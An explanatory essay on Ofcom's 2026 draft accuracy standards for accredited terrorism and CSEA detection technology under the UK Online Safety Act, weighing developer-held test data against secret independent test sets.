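Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom can order a service to use accredited technology to find terrorism content or child sexual abuse material. The technology must first meet minimum standards of accuracy. Ofcom published a draft of these standards in May 2026, and the government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September.

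The draft in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) sets no maximum error rate. Developers submit evidence, and assessors give each answer 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 if it has notable limitations and 0 otherwise. A tool needs at least 80% of the available points for performance metrics, 40% for each other objective and 60% overall. Developers must report the false-positive rate but can choose which other metrics are appropriate.

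Ofcom gives five illustrative questions on performance metrics, so a developer would need full marks on at least four to reach 80%. Full marks on the first require independent verification of the tool's performance, and documents on how the developer set its thresholds count as evidence for the fifth. Under the draft standards, test data should also be diverse enough to show whether a tool works on data "not seen during development". Assessors could therefore penalize a developer that tuned its threshold on the test set, if the documents revealed it.

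### Who should hold the test data

Developers choose and hold their own test data under Ofcom's approach. Ofcom consulted on adding independent performance tests in *Technology Notices to deal with terrorism content and/or CSEA content* (2024). Ofcom or a contractor would have withheld the test data so that developers couldn't use it to build their tools. But Ofcom rejected mandatory independent testing for now on legal, technical and cost grounds, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026).

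The main argument for secret data is that a developer can't tune a tool on examples it has never seen. Testing every tool on the same data also makes the results comparable. The National Crime Agency told Ofcom that using the same datasets, including real abuse images, could help build trust. It also asked who would supply, check and legally store the datasets.

Ofcom replied that even if it named a dataset for developers to use, it would have no straightforward way to know whether they had used extra processing to artificially improve their results. This is a good objection to letting developers run the test themselves, but it doesn't apply when an independent body runs the test on data the developer never receives. It therefore strengthens the case for secret test sets.

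The practical objections to a secret test set are more serious. Most organizations can't lawfully hold child abuse images, so a tester might depend on the same few collections that developers have already used. Ofcom acknowledged in 2024 that this could make tests on supposedly new material unreliable. A secret set also becomes outdated as online content changes, and outsiders can't check it for wrong labels. The tester would also have to limit how many versions a developer can submit, as with benchmarks whose test labels are kept on a server.

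A central test set also can't represent every service. Ofcom expects most of what a tool scans to be harmless, but harmless material on a messaging app differs from that on a video site, so the false-positive rate may differ too. When Ofcom accredits a tool, it doesn't know which service will use it.

Later tests could address some of these problems. In its 2024 proposal, Ofcom suggested testing a tool on data collected after its developer applied for accreditation, so the developer couldn't have used that data to build the submitted version. Under the 2026 approach, Ofcom will consider independent compatibility tests before it orders a particular platform to use a tool. If those tests include a fresh random sample of the platform's content, with labels the developer never sees, they could measure the false-positive rate on the content the tool will scan.
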